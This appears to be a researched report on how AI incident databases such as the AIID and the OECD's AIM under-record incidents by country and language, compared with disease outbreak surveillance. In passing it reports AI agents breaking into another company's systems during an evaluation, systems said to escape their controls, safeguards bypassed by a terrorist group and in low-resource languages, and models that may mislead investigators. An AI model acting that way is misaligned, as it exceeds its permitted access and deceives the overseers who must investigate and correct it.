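# Language and country gaps in global AI incident monitoring, compared with disease surveillance

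## How AI incidents and disease outbreaks come to be recorded

AI incident monitoring means collecting records of events in which artificial intelligence systems harm people, property or the environment. Like accident reporting in aviation, it lets people who build, buy or regulate a system learn from failures elsewhere. Few laws require anyone to report such events, so the public records rely mainly on journalism. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Human editors build the AIID from reports that contributors submit. AIM, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, finds incidents in news articles automatically.

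A record compiled from news reports misses incidents that the news does not cover. If an algorithm wrongly cut off welfare to families in a Lao-speaking district and no newspaper reported it, neither database would record the harm. The coverage gap is the difference between the incidents that happen in a country or among speakers of a language and those that are recorded. Public health agencies have faced the same problem for longer. Since the 1990s they have scanned the press for outbreaks alongside their official case counts, and researchers have measured some of what that scanning finds and misses.

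### Incident, hazard and near miss

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions that the OECD uses. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to count psychological injury as harm to health and disinformation as a breach of rights. A company can also cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by training a model on copyrighted text. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so.

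A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while the AIID classifies them as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. For a near miss to qualify, they require that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a scammer clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment, the AIID counts the event as an incident and AIM counts it as a hazard. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the AIID usually does not count it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, and they observe that no consensus definition had emerged by July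 2025. The OECD's definition, which covers only actual harm, is safer for comparing countries because near misses leave even less trace than harms do. "Incident" has that meaning here except in reference to the AIID's own records.

The AIID has a separate class for "issues", meaning risks that nobody has yet tied to a particular event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that such submissions had piled up in the review queue because the definition of an incident requires an event. Under the AIID's rules, a study that shows a lender's software treats one ethnic group worse, but names no refused applicant, is an issue. The incident count therefore stays low where academics study AI harms but reporters do not cover individual cases.

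### How a news story becomes an AIM entry

AIM depends on Event Registry, a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. AIM receives only the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". That leaves about 1,000 events a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

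1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, works from a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The same two models classify each article in the event from its own text, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles come out as hazards.
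3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and the other details, including the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, and the outlets' ranking within their own countries decides which three.
4. The software compares the new summary with those already in AIM and picks the ten closest. The model then judges whether any of them belongs with the new one.
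5. For four days after the event, AIM goes on adding articles to the entry. An article that appears later will probably turn into a separate entry.

The monitor's output does not fully match this account. Explanations accompanying entries on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in December 2026 refer to "complementary information" and "beneficial use", so the models evidently use more labels than the three in the method. The OECD also gives two different daily figures on the same page, around 10 incidents or hazards and an average of 30. The running total rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026, when the OECD's listing ran up to the 14th, to about 19,533 on 2 December, or roughly 24 new entries a day. Part of this growth may come from the OECD's ongoing reprocessing of its pre-November 2024 entries.

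AIM's entries include hazards and duplicates as well as distinct incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 14,530 entries in AIM in spring 2026, of which 5,312, or 37%, were hazards. Some of these are remote, such as a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit, which AIM recorded on 1 December. Duplicates are a larger problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got 77 full matches. After they removed general trend stories and repeated entries, three individual cases remained. The four-day window must explain some of the repetition, since lawsuits and retrospectives keep a death in the news for months.

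Merging can also wrongly join separate events. One entry dated 1 December combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with a real attack on Canadian government systems, and lists both under the United Kingdom. A second entry of the same date covers the Canadian attack alone. Counts of AIM entries by country depend on country labels, which need care because a model infers each one from three articles. An entry dated 14 September about OpenAI and Anthropic systems escaping their controls is labelled "Israel", although nothing in its summary takes place there.

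It is unclear whether AIM's news feed includes languages other than English. An older OECD note, *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, gives the figure as over 150,000 English articles a day. The current page gives the same number without the word "English", which could mean that the feed has become multilingual or only that the description is shorter. AIM has entries from Egypt, South Korea, Bangladesh and Bosnia, so it covers events well outside the English-speaking world, but it could have found them through English-language reports. AIM draws on reputable outlets chosen by web traffic rank, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). This criterion works against small local papers in any language.

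The older note also reports that the classifier used at the time had a recall of 90%, meaning that it recognised 90% of the true incidents in its test material. That material consisted of sentences from news articles, so the score measures how well the software recognised incidents in news text and does not cover incidents that no article described. The OECD itself regards AIM as holding only a subset of the world's incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal planned to let the public submit incidents directly, so that incidents could be recorded without press coverage. In December 2026 the OECD was still developing that process.

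### How a submission becomes an AIID record

The AIID relies on people to submit incidents they have read about. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Some set up keyword alerts, and some use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. The database aims to cover the world, but its coverage still depends largely on what just over a hundred people read.

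In the process Atherton and McGregor describe, editors then enter the source as a "report", which is evidence, before they create or update the "incident ID", the database's own short account of the event. To qualify, the source must describe, with adequate evidence, a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, and harm or near harm. The causal test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors also search for an existing record. They add a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the original incident however many months have passed, and this is where human editing most clearly improves on AIM's four-day window.

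This limits how many incidents the database records. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, about four reports per incident. The database held 1,460 incidents by spring 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that it added 148 more from May to July, or between one and two a day. AIM adds about 24 entries a day, roughly fifteen times as many, but these include hazards and duplicates, so the ratio overstates the difference in coverage.

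Editors prefer some kinds of source to others, and this affects how well different countries are covered. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor rank primary public documents first: court filings, regulators' notices and recall reports. Next come independent journalism with a stable public address, specialised or local sources with unique facts, and finally first-hand social media posts. This ranking is sensible for accuracy, but it gives editors less to work with when a country's courts and regulators publish little, even if an incident there is common knowledge. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and name language and press freedom among the causes. They ask editors to search local outlets and non-English terms "when feasible". Their expectation is based on knowledge of the queue rather than on counts by country.

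### How health agencies find outbreaks

Epidemiologists distinguish two ways of learning about an outbreak. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics and laboratories count cases and report the numbers through official channels. In event-based surveillance, analysts look for signs of an outbreak in news, rumours and other unofficial reports. Hartley, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*, write that clinical and laboratory data often trail events by days or months, while informal reports can come sooner but produce more false alarms. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, list political causes of delay in official channels, including clearance through several levels of government and fear for trade and tourism, along with surveillance systems that hardly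 function.

Four event-based systems matter most for the comparison with AI:

- ProMED, founded in 1994, relies on people: by 2010 it had more than 40,000 subscribers in over 160 countries, who sent in reports, mostly media articles, for specialists to screen before posting about seven a day.
- The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada and the World Health Organization (WHO) started as a prototype in 1997, pulls articles from commercial news aggregators every 15 minutes, publishes the plainly relevant ones automatically and leaves the doubtful ones to analysts.
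- HealthMap, launched in 2006 by a group at Children's Hospital Boston, gathers alerts every hour from news aggregators, ProMED and the WHO, and plots them on a public map.
- Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) is a newer, WHO-led system in which public health teams in many countries work from a shared stream of news and other public sources.

The AIID works much like ProMED, and AIM resembles HealthMap. All four are forms of event-based surveillance and depend on what people choose to publish.

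The WHO treats a newspaper story about an unexplained fever as the start of an inquiry, and the International Health Regulations require member states to maintain the means of verifying such reports. Nobody does this for AI incidents. The OECD does not independently verify the articles in AIM, and the AIID records allegations without ruling on them. AI also has little indicator-based reporting. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California had AI-specific reporting duties, with New York to follow in 2027, and that none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

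Verification also makes it possible to measure what share of outbreaks a monitoring system detects. Keller and colleagues report that the WHO reviewed the period from July 1998 to August 2001 and verified 578 outbreaks, of which GPHIN had been the first to pick up 56%. Calculating that percentage required a list of confirmed outbreaks. AI has no such list outside a few fields such as vehicle crashes, so nobody can say what percentage of incidents AIM or the AIID detects, in English or in any other language. Much of what one can say about missing AI incidents is therefore inferred from disease surveillance.

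### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe how AI incidents reach a public database as a funnel with six filters. They think one of the cases least likely to get through is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

The first is detection, which requires the harm to take a form that someone can notice. An applicant sees one refusal, and only someone who can see many refusals can spot the pattern. The second is attribution, which requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Applicants may well believe that a bank clerk turned them down. The third is recording, which requires a document that survives, such as a written complaint that the branch keeps. The fourth is disclosure, which requires that document to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist, a lawyer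 or a regulator. The fifth is capture by the database. An article in the local press counts only if it enters Event Registry's stream or one of the AIID's contributors reads it. The last is scope. A well-documented disparity can still be excluded because it may not contain a specific event.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases at these stages multiply. They give no pass rates, and nobody has measured any, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose two countries have 1,000 incidents each, and that 80% of the incidents that reach each stage get through it in country A, compared with 50% in country B.

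| Incidents left after | Country A (0.8 at each filter) | Country B (0.5 at each filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 800 | 500 |
| Attribution | 640 | 250 |
| Recording | 512 | 125 |
| Disclosure | 410 | 63 |
| Capture | 328 | 31 |
| Scope | 262 | 16 |

The database records 26% of country A's incidents (0.8 to the sixth power) and 1.6% of country B's (0.5 to the sixth power). The two countries have the same amount of harm, but their recorded counts differ 17-fold, even though no single filter differs by more than a factor of 1.6. A country with a low recording rate can also easily end up with no recorded incidents. If each country had only 50 incidents in a year, the chance that none reached the database would be about 45% for country B and less than one in a million for country A.

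The calculation assumes that every incident in a country has the same chance of passing a given filter, whether or not it passed the others. In practice, a fatal robotaxi crash is easy to detect, easy to attribute and certain to make the news, while the credit-scoring case has a low chance at every filter. Suppose half of country B's incidents are dramatic, with a pass rate of 0.9 at each filter, and half are quiet, with a pass rate of 0.1. The average pass rate across all its incidents is still 0.5, but now 27% of them reach the database, slightly more than in country A, and practically all of those are dramatic. The 17-fold figure therefore does not estimate any actual gap. The same average pass rates can produce a huge shortfall in the count or none, depending on how strongly passing one filter is linked to passing the others, and even when there is no shortfall, an entire class of harm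 can be missing from the record.

The funnel accounts for only one of the things that move a count. Mengesha and colleagues separate three: exposure, which is how much AI use there is in a place and so how much opportunity for harm; the frequency of harm per unit of exposure; and reporting propensity, the chance that an incident, once it has happened, is reported. If reporting propensity covers the whole route into the database, the expected count is the product of the three:

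recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

A country may therefore have few recorded incidents because it has little AI, because its AI is safe, or because many incidents there go unrecorded, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

The best way to record more incidents depends on the stage at which they are lost. In the simple version of country B, if a database could process every language perfectly, capture would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the number of recorded incidents would double, from 16 to 31 per 1,000. Country A would still have eight times as many recorded incidents.

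## Four views of why incidents go unrecorded

People who study why AI failures or disease outbreaks go unreported offer four main explanations. Some think too few people are looking. Others think those who know keep quiet because speaking up would hurt them. A third group points to AI developers, who hold the most information and rarely have to release it. A fourth points to users, whom nobody asks. Each explanation has its own remedy, and money spent on one may do little if a different explanation is correct.

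### Too few local eyes

African countries account for only a few percent of the entries in AIM and the AIID. Marie Iradukunda, a research associate at the ILINA Program, works on how countries of the Global South govern the most capable AI models. Her paper *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that the work of noticing AI harms and making them public has hardly begun in Africa. She does not blame the databases, and acknowledges that the AIID already scans African news sources and fact-checking services.

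Iradukunda draws support from the African entries, which are mostly deepfakes, scams and fraud. These harms are easy to discover, since a fake video circulates in public and a fraud victim can see that the money has gone. Wrongful refusals by a ministry's benefits software are much harder to spot. She thinks weak monitoring plausibly explains why the visible harms dominate. But scams may also actually be a larger share of AI harm in countries where few ministries use AI yet. Finding out would require looking for the less visible failures, which is more or less what she wants people to do.

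She also argues that the rest of the world has a stake in this, because companies sell the same models everywhere and a failure that appears first in Africa can serve as a warning elsewhere. One example is a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, the West African terrorist group, had used six widely available AI systems, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to plan attacks and to design and fix weapons. The group had found ways around the safeguards that its allies abroad could also use. Her other example is that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. A model may help with a request in one of these languages that it would refuse in English, and many speakers of African languages live outside Africa.

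She proposes supporting local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, and having African governments set up national monitoring and share their findings with other countries. Of the six filters between a harm and a record, this would mainly improve detection, attribution and recording, whereas translation software helps only with capture.

### Silence pays

Often somebody knows about an incident that goes unrecorded. A health ministry that finds an unexplained cluster of deaths can tell the WHO, or it can wait and hope that the cluster fades. Catherine Worsnop, who studies international health rules at the University of Maryland, argues in *Concealing Disease* (2019) that policy on slow outbreak reporting concentrates on countries' capacity to detect disease and largely ignores their economic and political reasons for hiding it. She concludes from data on reporting between 1996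 and 2014 that both unwillingness and inability delay reports. She still considers better surveillance critical, but thinks it may not be enough unless countries also have less to lose by reporting.

Much of the harm to a country that reports an outbreak comes from trade and travel barriers imposed by other states. The WHO advises against excessive barriers, but close to a quarter of states imposed them during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to Worsnop, who suspects that the WHO's declaration of an international emergency can make matters worse. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) examines the same problem during COVID-19 and attributes the rules' failure to the unintended effects of giving states information, rather than to states that never meant to comply. Think Global Health points out that political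 and economic barriers within countries also delay reports from local to national officials.

A simple inequality shows how a self-interested government might decide. Suppose that barriers after a report would cost it S and that foreign aid would be worth A. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the outbreak anyway with probability q, in which case it suffers the barriers and also loses D through other states' distrust. Reporting costs S − A and silence costs q(S + D) on average, so the government reports when

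S − A < q × (S + D)

If S is 100 and A and D are 20 each, the government reports only when the chance of exposure is above 67%. If other states halve the barriers, that threshold falls to 43%. If they double the aid instead, it falls to 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that lower barriers or more aid can lead a government to report, as can punishing concealment.

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) presents a game-theoretic model of this problem. The model includes a country's earlier decision about how much to invest in surveillance, which the inequality leaves out. A government has less reason to look for outbreaks if it expects to suffer for what it finds. The paper also considers "preemptive sanctions", which other states impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. Such sanctions can weaken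 the case for silence, since a government that says nothing may face them anyway.

Several people have made the same kind of argument about AI companies. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, expected companies to become major contributors of incident data, but they have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes much of this to liability. Recording an incident documents a harm, which a plaintiff must establish to sue for damages, and a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to obtain a company's candid account of what went wrong and why. McGregor calls this a "perverse incentive structure", because the engineers who best understand a failure work for the companies with most to lose by describing it. The legal risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits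 pending. Companies do collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, but they don't label them as harms.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insurance for AI, describes the same behaviour in cybersecurity, where firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It proposes streamlining voluntary, anonymised reporting until it becomes "the path of least resistance, not a reputational risk". McGregor wants in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. He wants governments to begin with security incidents, where companies already accept that sharing data benefits everyone, and in the longer run he wants blameless reporting on the aviation model. India's planned national AI incident database is similarly designed to keep reporting separate from penalties, according to *Mapping General-Purpose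 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a representative of The Future Society, a think tank, argues that reporting lowers a company's legal risk rather than raises it, because a company that took part in monitoring and acted on what it learned has evidence of due diligence. Reporting could lower the risk for some companies and raise it for others, since a record that engineers found a fault helps the defence if they fixed it and the plaintiff if they carried on regardless.

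Nobody appears to have extended Worsnop's argument to AI by claiming that governments hide AI incidents because they fear how other states will react. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) comes closest. It describes strategic reasons for states to conceal how they use AI in diplomacy, intelligence and security, but it doesn't address concealing AI failures. Mengesha and colleagues mention that national security leads to the suppression of some terrorism-related incidents, but this also has little to do with barriers. The argument may not transfer well to AI. Most countries import their most capable AI, so an incident there embarrasses a foreign supplier at least as much as the government. A ministry has more reason to hide a failure of its own welfare algorithm, but mostly from its country's voters rather than from other states.

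### Developers know most

Some incidents happen where no journalist or user could see them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation at OpenAI. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of this and similar cases only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several places already had reporting laws, but some of the incidents fell outside them, and Kara takes this as a sign that the laws leave important gaps.

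An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), argues that organisations that build and deploy frontier AI systems should report the information needed to manage the systems' risks, because they hold much of it. Foreign governments have begun to ask for such reporting too. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) says that countries pressed Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting in October 2026 to report faster when their systems are involved in cyberattacks.

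In its brief, GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigators for serious incidents, because it does not think a company's own account is enough. The summer's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. To give investigators the evidence they need, GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. After an investigation, developers would have to plan repairs, somebody would check that they made them, and other companies would learn what had gone wrong.

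The brief is written for policymakers in American states and the EU, but its approach could matter a good deal for countries with few recorded incidents. A developer that hosts its own model has records of conversations in Hausa and Lao as well as English, whether or not the countries where those languages are spoken have a local press. It can also count things that no individual user could notice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Only the company can estimate that total, since a reporter could find just a few of these people.

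### Users and deployers see what developers miss

Like GovAI, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, starts from the fact that governments learn about the safety of frontier models mainly from the companies that develop them, but he draws a different conclusion. He told a virtual meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026 that this is so even though businesses and governments everywhere use the models. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he added that "we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses". Many of these do not currently have to be reported, but others could learn from them, as airlines learn from one another's near misses. He proposed that interested countries start a pilot to collect and exchange such reports.

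Singapore has a particular reason to want this. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, warned in May that countries may come to rely on AI systems that they neither control nor can fully inspect, and that policymakers may understand little when one fails. A government in this position cannot easily order a foreign company to open its logs, but it can ask its own hospitals and banks what went wrong.

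The technical case for asking users rests largely on open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download and run. Once a model runs on someone else's computer, its developer no longer sees what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reports from the whole supply chain: the developer, the companies that turn the model into a product, and those that deploy it. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. They also doubt that investigators can take a model's own behaviour at face value, since its training may reward it for misleading them.

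Even a developer that runs its own model may see only part of an incident. Suppose a chatbot gives someone usable advice on making a weapon. The company has a record of the conversation, and the police or a hospital may later learn of the victims, but neither can connect the two alone. Gomez and colleagues applied an eight-part test for escalating AI incidents to ten cases and found a class of incidents that fits this description. They recommend that companies report certain dangerous events before anyone has confirmed harm. Their finding also supports Wong's view, because someone outside the company still has to provide the information about victims.

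### How the views fit together

These views are mostly compatible, and their proponents borrow from one another. GovAI wants to try safe harbours, which would address the problem McGregor describes by protecting companies that report early and candidly. Matias and Zhang think that New York's new law gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and ask for systems that make reporting easier. Like Wong, Iradukunda wants countries to share what they learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

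A mixture makes sense because an incident can enter a record through the press, developers or users, and any one of them is enough. If the press reported 10% of a country's incidents, developers 20% and users 10%, and the three were independent, together they would report 35% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Nobody knows the real figures, and the three are unlikely to be independent. Fear of the same lawsuit can stop both a developer and the bank that uses its model from reporting an incident. A harm that nobody recognises as an AI failure won't be recorded through any of the three routes.

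More local journalists would raise q in the inequality above, the chance that somebody exposes a concealed event, so Iradukunda's remedy could work even where Worsnop's diagnosis is right. It could also backfire, because a company that expects scrutiny may investigate less or stop putting its findings in writing.

### Where they part

Nobody in this debate objects to databases covering more languages, but they would disagree about how much this achieves. If local newspapers report many AI failures that English-speaking editors never see, reading those newspapers should add many incidents. According to Iradukunda, however, many of the harms never reached a newspaper, and according to McGregor, the people who know about them have legal reasons not to write them down. If either is right, a database could cover sources in every African language and still find few incidents.

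The need for a free press is a harder question. Funding journalists does little good if no editor dares to print what they find. A government hiding an outbreak may also endanger people who want to report it, according to a 2017 article from Oxford University Press. Wong's pilot would exchange reports securely between countries and could in principle work without newspapers. But officials might then decide what to pass on, with nobody outside government able to contradict them.

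Iradukunda and Worsnop disagree mainly about whether incidents go unreported through inability or choice, though neither rules out the other cause. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which deals with India, lists limited awareness and fear of legal consequences among the barriers. If inability is the main problem, reports should come faster as countries get better at detecting incidents. If choice is, reports should come more slowly where reporting has worse consequences for those who report. The two causes are hard to separate because a government or company can choose to remain unable to detect incidents. If it never set up monitoring, outsiders can't tell whether it lacked the money or preferred not to know.

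Developers could report everything they saw and still miss many incidents if much of the harm comes from downloaded models, or from decisions that a bank or ministry makes after the model has answered. They would miss few if most harm occurs on systems they host and leaves traces they can recognise in any language.

Finally, they disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory. GovAI wants stronger legal duties, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends legal provisions to mandate or encourage reporting because people have too little motive to report voluntarily. Wong's pilot would be voluntary, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The California report suggests that voluntary systems may work better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or when safe harbours protect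 them. A bank might readily tell other banks about a new kind of AI fraud but not report bias in its own lending software. A legal duty could get that bias reported too, but only if the bank has looked for it and a regulator can tell when the bank fails to report it.

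## How uneven AI incident records are by country and language

Researchers have mostly measured uneven coverage by the percentage of a database's entries that come from one country or continent. The fullest breakdown by country covers the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" to which anyone can submit cases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, published in January 2025, analyses the 905 entries in the repository on 5 May 2024. Nearly half were from the United States. The table's last column divides a country's share of entries by its approximate share of world population, so a value of 1 means the two shares match.

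| Country | Entries | Share of entries | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 4.2% | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 17.4% | 0.34 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 0.13 |

The AIAAIC repository had more than 80 times as many American entries per person as Indian ones. Some of this gap may arise because its country field covers an incident's origin as well as the place it mainly affected, so AIAAIC may record a fault in an American product as American even if the harm occurred elsewhere. Another 26 entries are labelled "USA; Global". The repository also includes controversies that fall outside the OECD's definition of an incident, such as scientific journals printing papers with AI-written introductions.

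According to Iradukunda, Africa accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in the AIID from February 2020 to July 2026. Nobody seems to have published a newer country-by-country count of a whole database, or any share for Latin America or the Arab world.

AIM's public listing gives a rough idea of more recent coverage. Taking the first 17 entries from each of the OECD's listings from late April, 10 November and 1 December 2026 gives 51 entries. Twelve (24%) are labelled United States, seven South Korea, five China, five United Kingdom and four Türkiye. India and Egypt have two each, and no other African country and no Latin American country appears. These are three batches of consecutive news rather than a random sample. Even a random sample of 51 entries would miss a region with a 3% share about one time in five.

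Both Egyptian entries concern fakes of famous people: an image of the actress Nabila Ebeid looking ill, and a leaked song in a cloned version of the singer Sherine Abdel Wahab's voice. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Impersonate Al-Azhar Grand Imam for Fraudulent Medical Ads* (2026) describes a third Egyptian case of this kind. The South Korean entries are more varied. Besides celebrity fakes, they include a justice ministry that exposed the personal data of 507 people in parole records, and a procurement official who uploaded 189 committee members' photographs to ChatGPT. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Security Flaws Lead to Data Exposure Risks in South Korea* (2026) adds company chatbots that gave out sensitive data on request. Iradukunda thinks this sort of failure inside institutions goes unnoticed in Africa, but in South Korea at least some reach the press. So few entries can't establish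 a difference between the two countries, but they are a reason to compare the kinds of incident recorded in each as well as the totals.

AIM's country totals also include entries in which no harm occurred. All three Turkish entries in the April listing are hazards: a demonstration of attack drones, a warning from bar associations about a planned legal platform, and an intelligence academy's report on cyber risks. In the same listing, AIM classed a South Korean brokerage's fraud detection system as an incident because it had blocked suspicious transactions. By November the OECD was describing AIM as a monitor of "media discourse", which fairly describes what the country totals measure.

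### Which languages the databases read

The OECD's older method note and current method page leave it unclear whether the 150,000 articles a day behind AIM are all in English. Two other descriptions differ somewhat from these and from each other. The OECD page introducing the monitor mentions 150,000 news sources worldwide and more than a million stories a day. *Discover the Power of newsAPI.ai* (Kappus, 2024) describes Event Registry's own service as covering over 150,000 publishers in more than 60 languages.

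Event Registry's whole collection is therefore multilingual, but it is unclear how much of it AIM receives. The figure of 150,000 articles could cover only the English part, about 15%, of a stream of more than a million stories. It could also be an error, with "articles" written instead of "sources".

The entries suggest that AIM now draws on news in languages other than English. One from November reports a Bulgarian ombudsman's objections to automated reviews of disability decisions and uses the Bulgarian abbreviations for the medical commissions involved. Another describes fraudsters in the Turkish province of Kocaeli who hacked WhatsApp accounts and used AI to imitate the owners' writing style. Stories this local rarely make the international press, although English-language news services in Bulgaria and Türkiye could have carried them. Checking the language of the articles behind a few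 hundred entries would show whether AIM uses non-English sources.

The evidence that AIM relied on English-language stories is stronger for its older entries. Until November 2024, its incident-detection software used RoBERTa, a language model trained on English text. If the feed or the software became multilingual after that, entries from countries such as South Korea and Türkiye would have risen even if the number of incidents there had not. The OECD has relabelled its older entries, but this doesn't add stories the earlier software missed. Iradukunda's African average spans both periods, so it may understate AIM's current coverage of Africa.

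Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID on 10 March 2025, and describe the reports as "almost exclusively" from English-language media. They mention this as a limitation and give no percentage. The source list in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* fits their description. The eight outlets that had supplied the most reports by May 2024 all publish in English and are British or American. The Guardian had supplied 143, the Verge 95 and the New York Times 94.

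English-language reports can still describe incidents in non-English-speaking countries. Richards and colleagues discuss several AIID cases of this kind, including fake nude images of girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and a French interior decorator who sent $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. Pitt's fame must have helped the second case get English-language coverage. A French family wrongly refused a benefit would have been much less likely to get it. Relying only on English-language reports therefore reduces the number of incidents recorded from France or Spain, and probably also skews the recorded ones towards the sensational.

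### Why the AIID has the larger African share

The AIID's sources are almost all in English, yet Africa's share of its entries is three times Africa's share of AIM's. This is partly because the AIID deliberately scans African news outlets and fact-checking services, whereas AIM uses the AI-related events that Event Registry supplies. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake videos and scam advertisements, which would also help to explain why these make up most of the AIID's African entries.

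AIM probably holds more African incidents than the AIID, even though they make up a smaller share of its entries. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in AIM and 1,460 in the AIID in spring 2026. At those totals, 1.3% of AIM is about 120 African incidents and 4.2% of the AIID is about 61. These figures are rough because the periods don't match exactly and an average of shares isn't the same as a share of the total.

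AIM's repeated entries could account for the rest of the difference. Suppose 4 of every 100 actual incidents in the news are African, and AIM records each of those once but each of the others three times because of lawsuits and follow-up stories. African incidents would then make up 4 of 292 entries, or 1.4%, even though AIM missed none of them. Nobody has measured whether duplicates are concentrated in heavily covered countries, but the American chatbot cases described earlier, where three cases produced 77 matches, suggest they could be.

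The AIID's share depends on very few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents published by May 2024. One of the prolific submitters told Richards and colleagues informally that they stopped looking for more articles on an incident when further articles added nothing new, or when they ran out of time. The database had received about four submissions per incident by spring 2026, so 61 African incidents would correspond to around 245 submissions, roughly as many as six average named contributors send. If a few people started or stopped reading the Kenyan and Nigerian press, the African share could change substantially even if nothing changed in Africa.

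### Population and AI use as yardsticks

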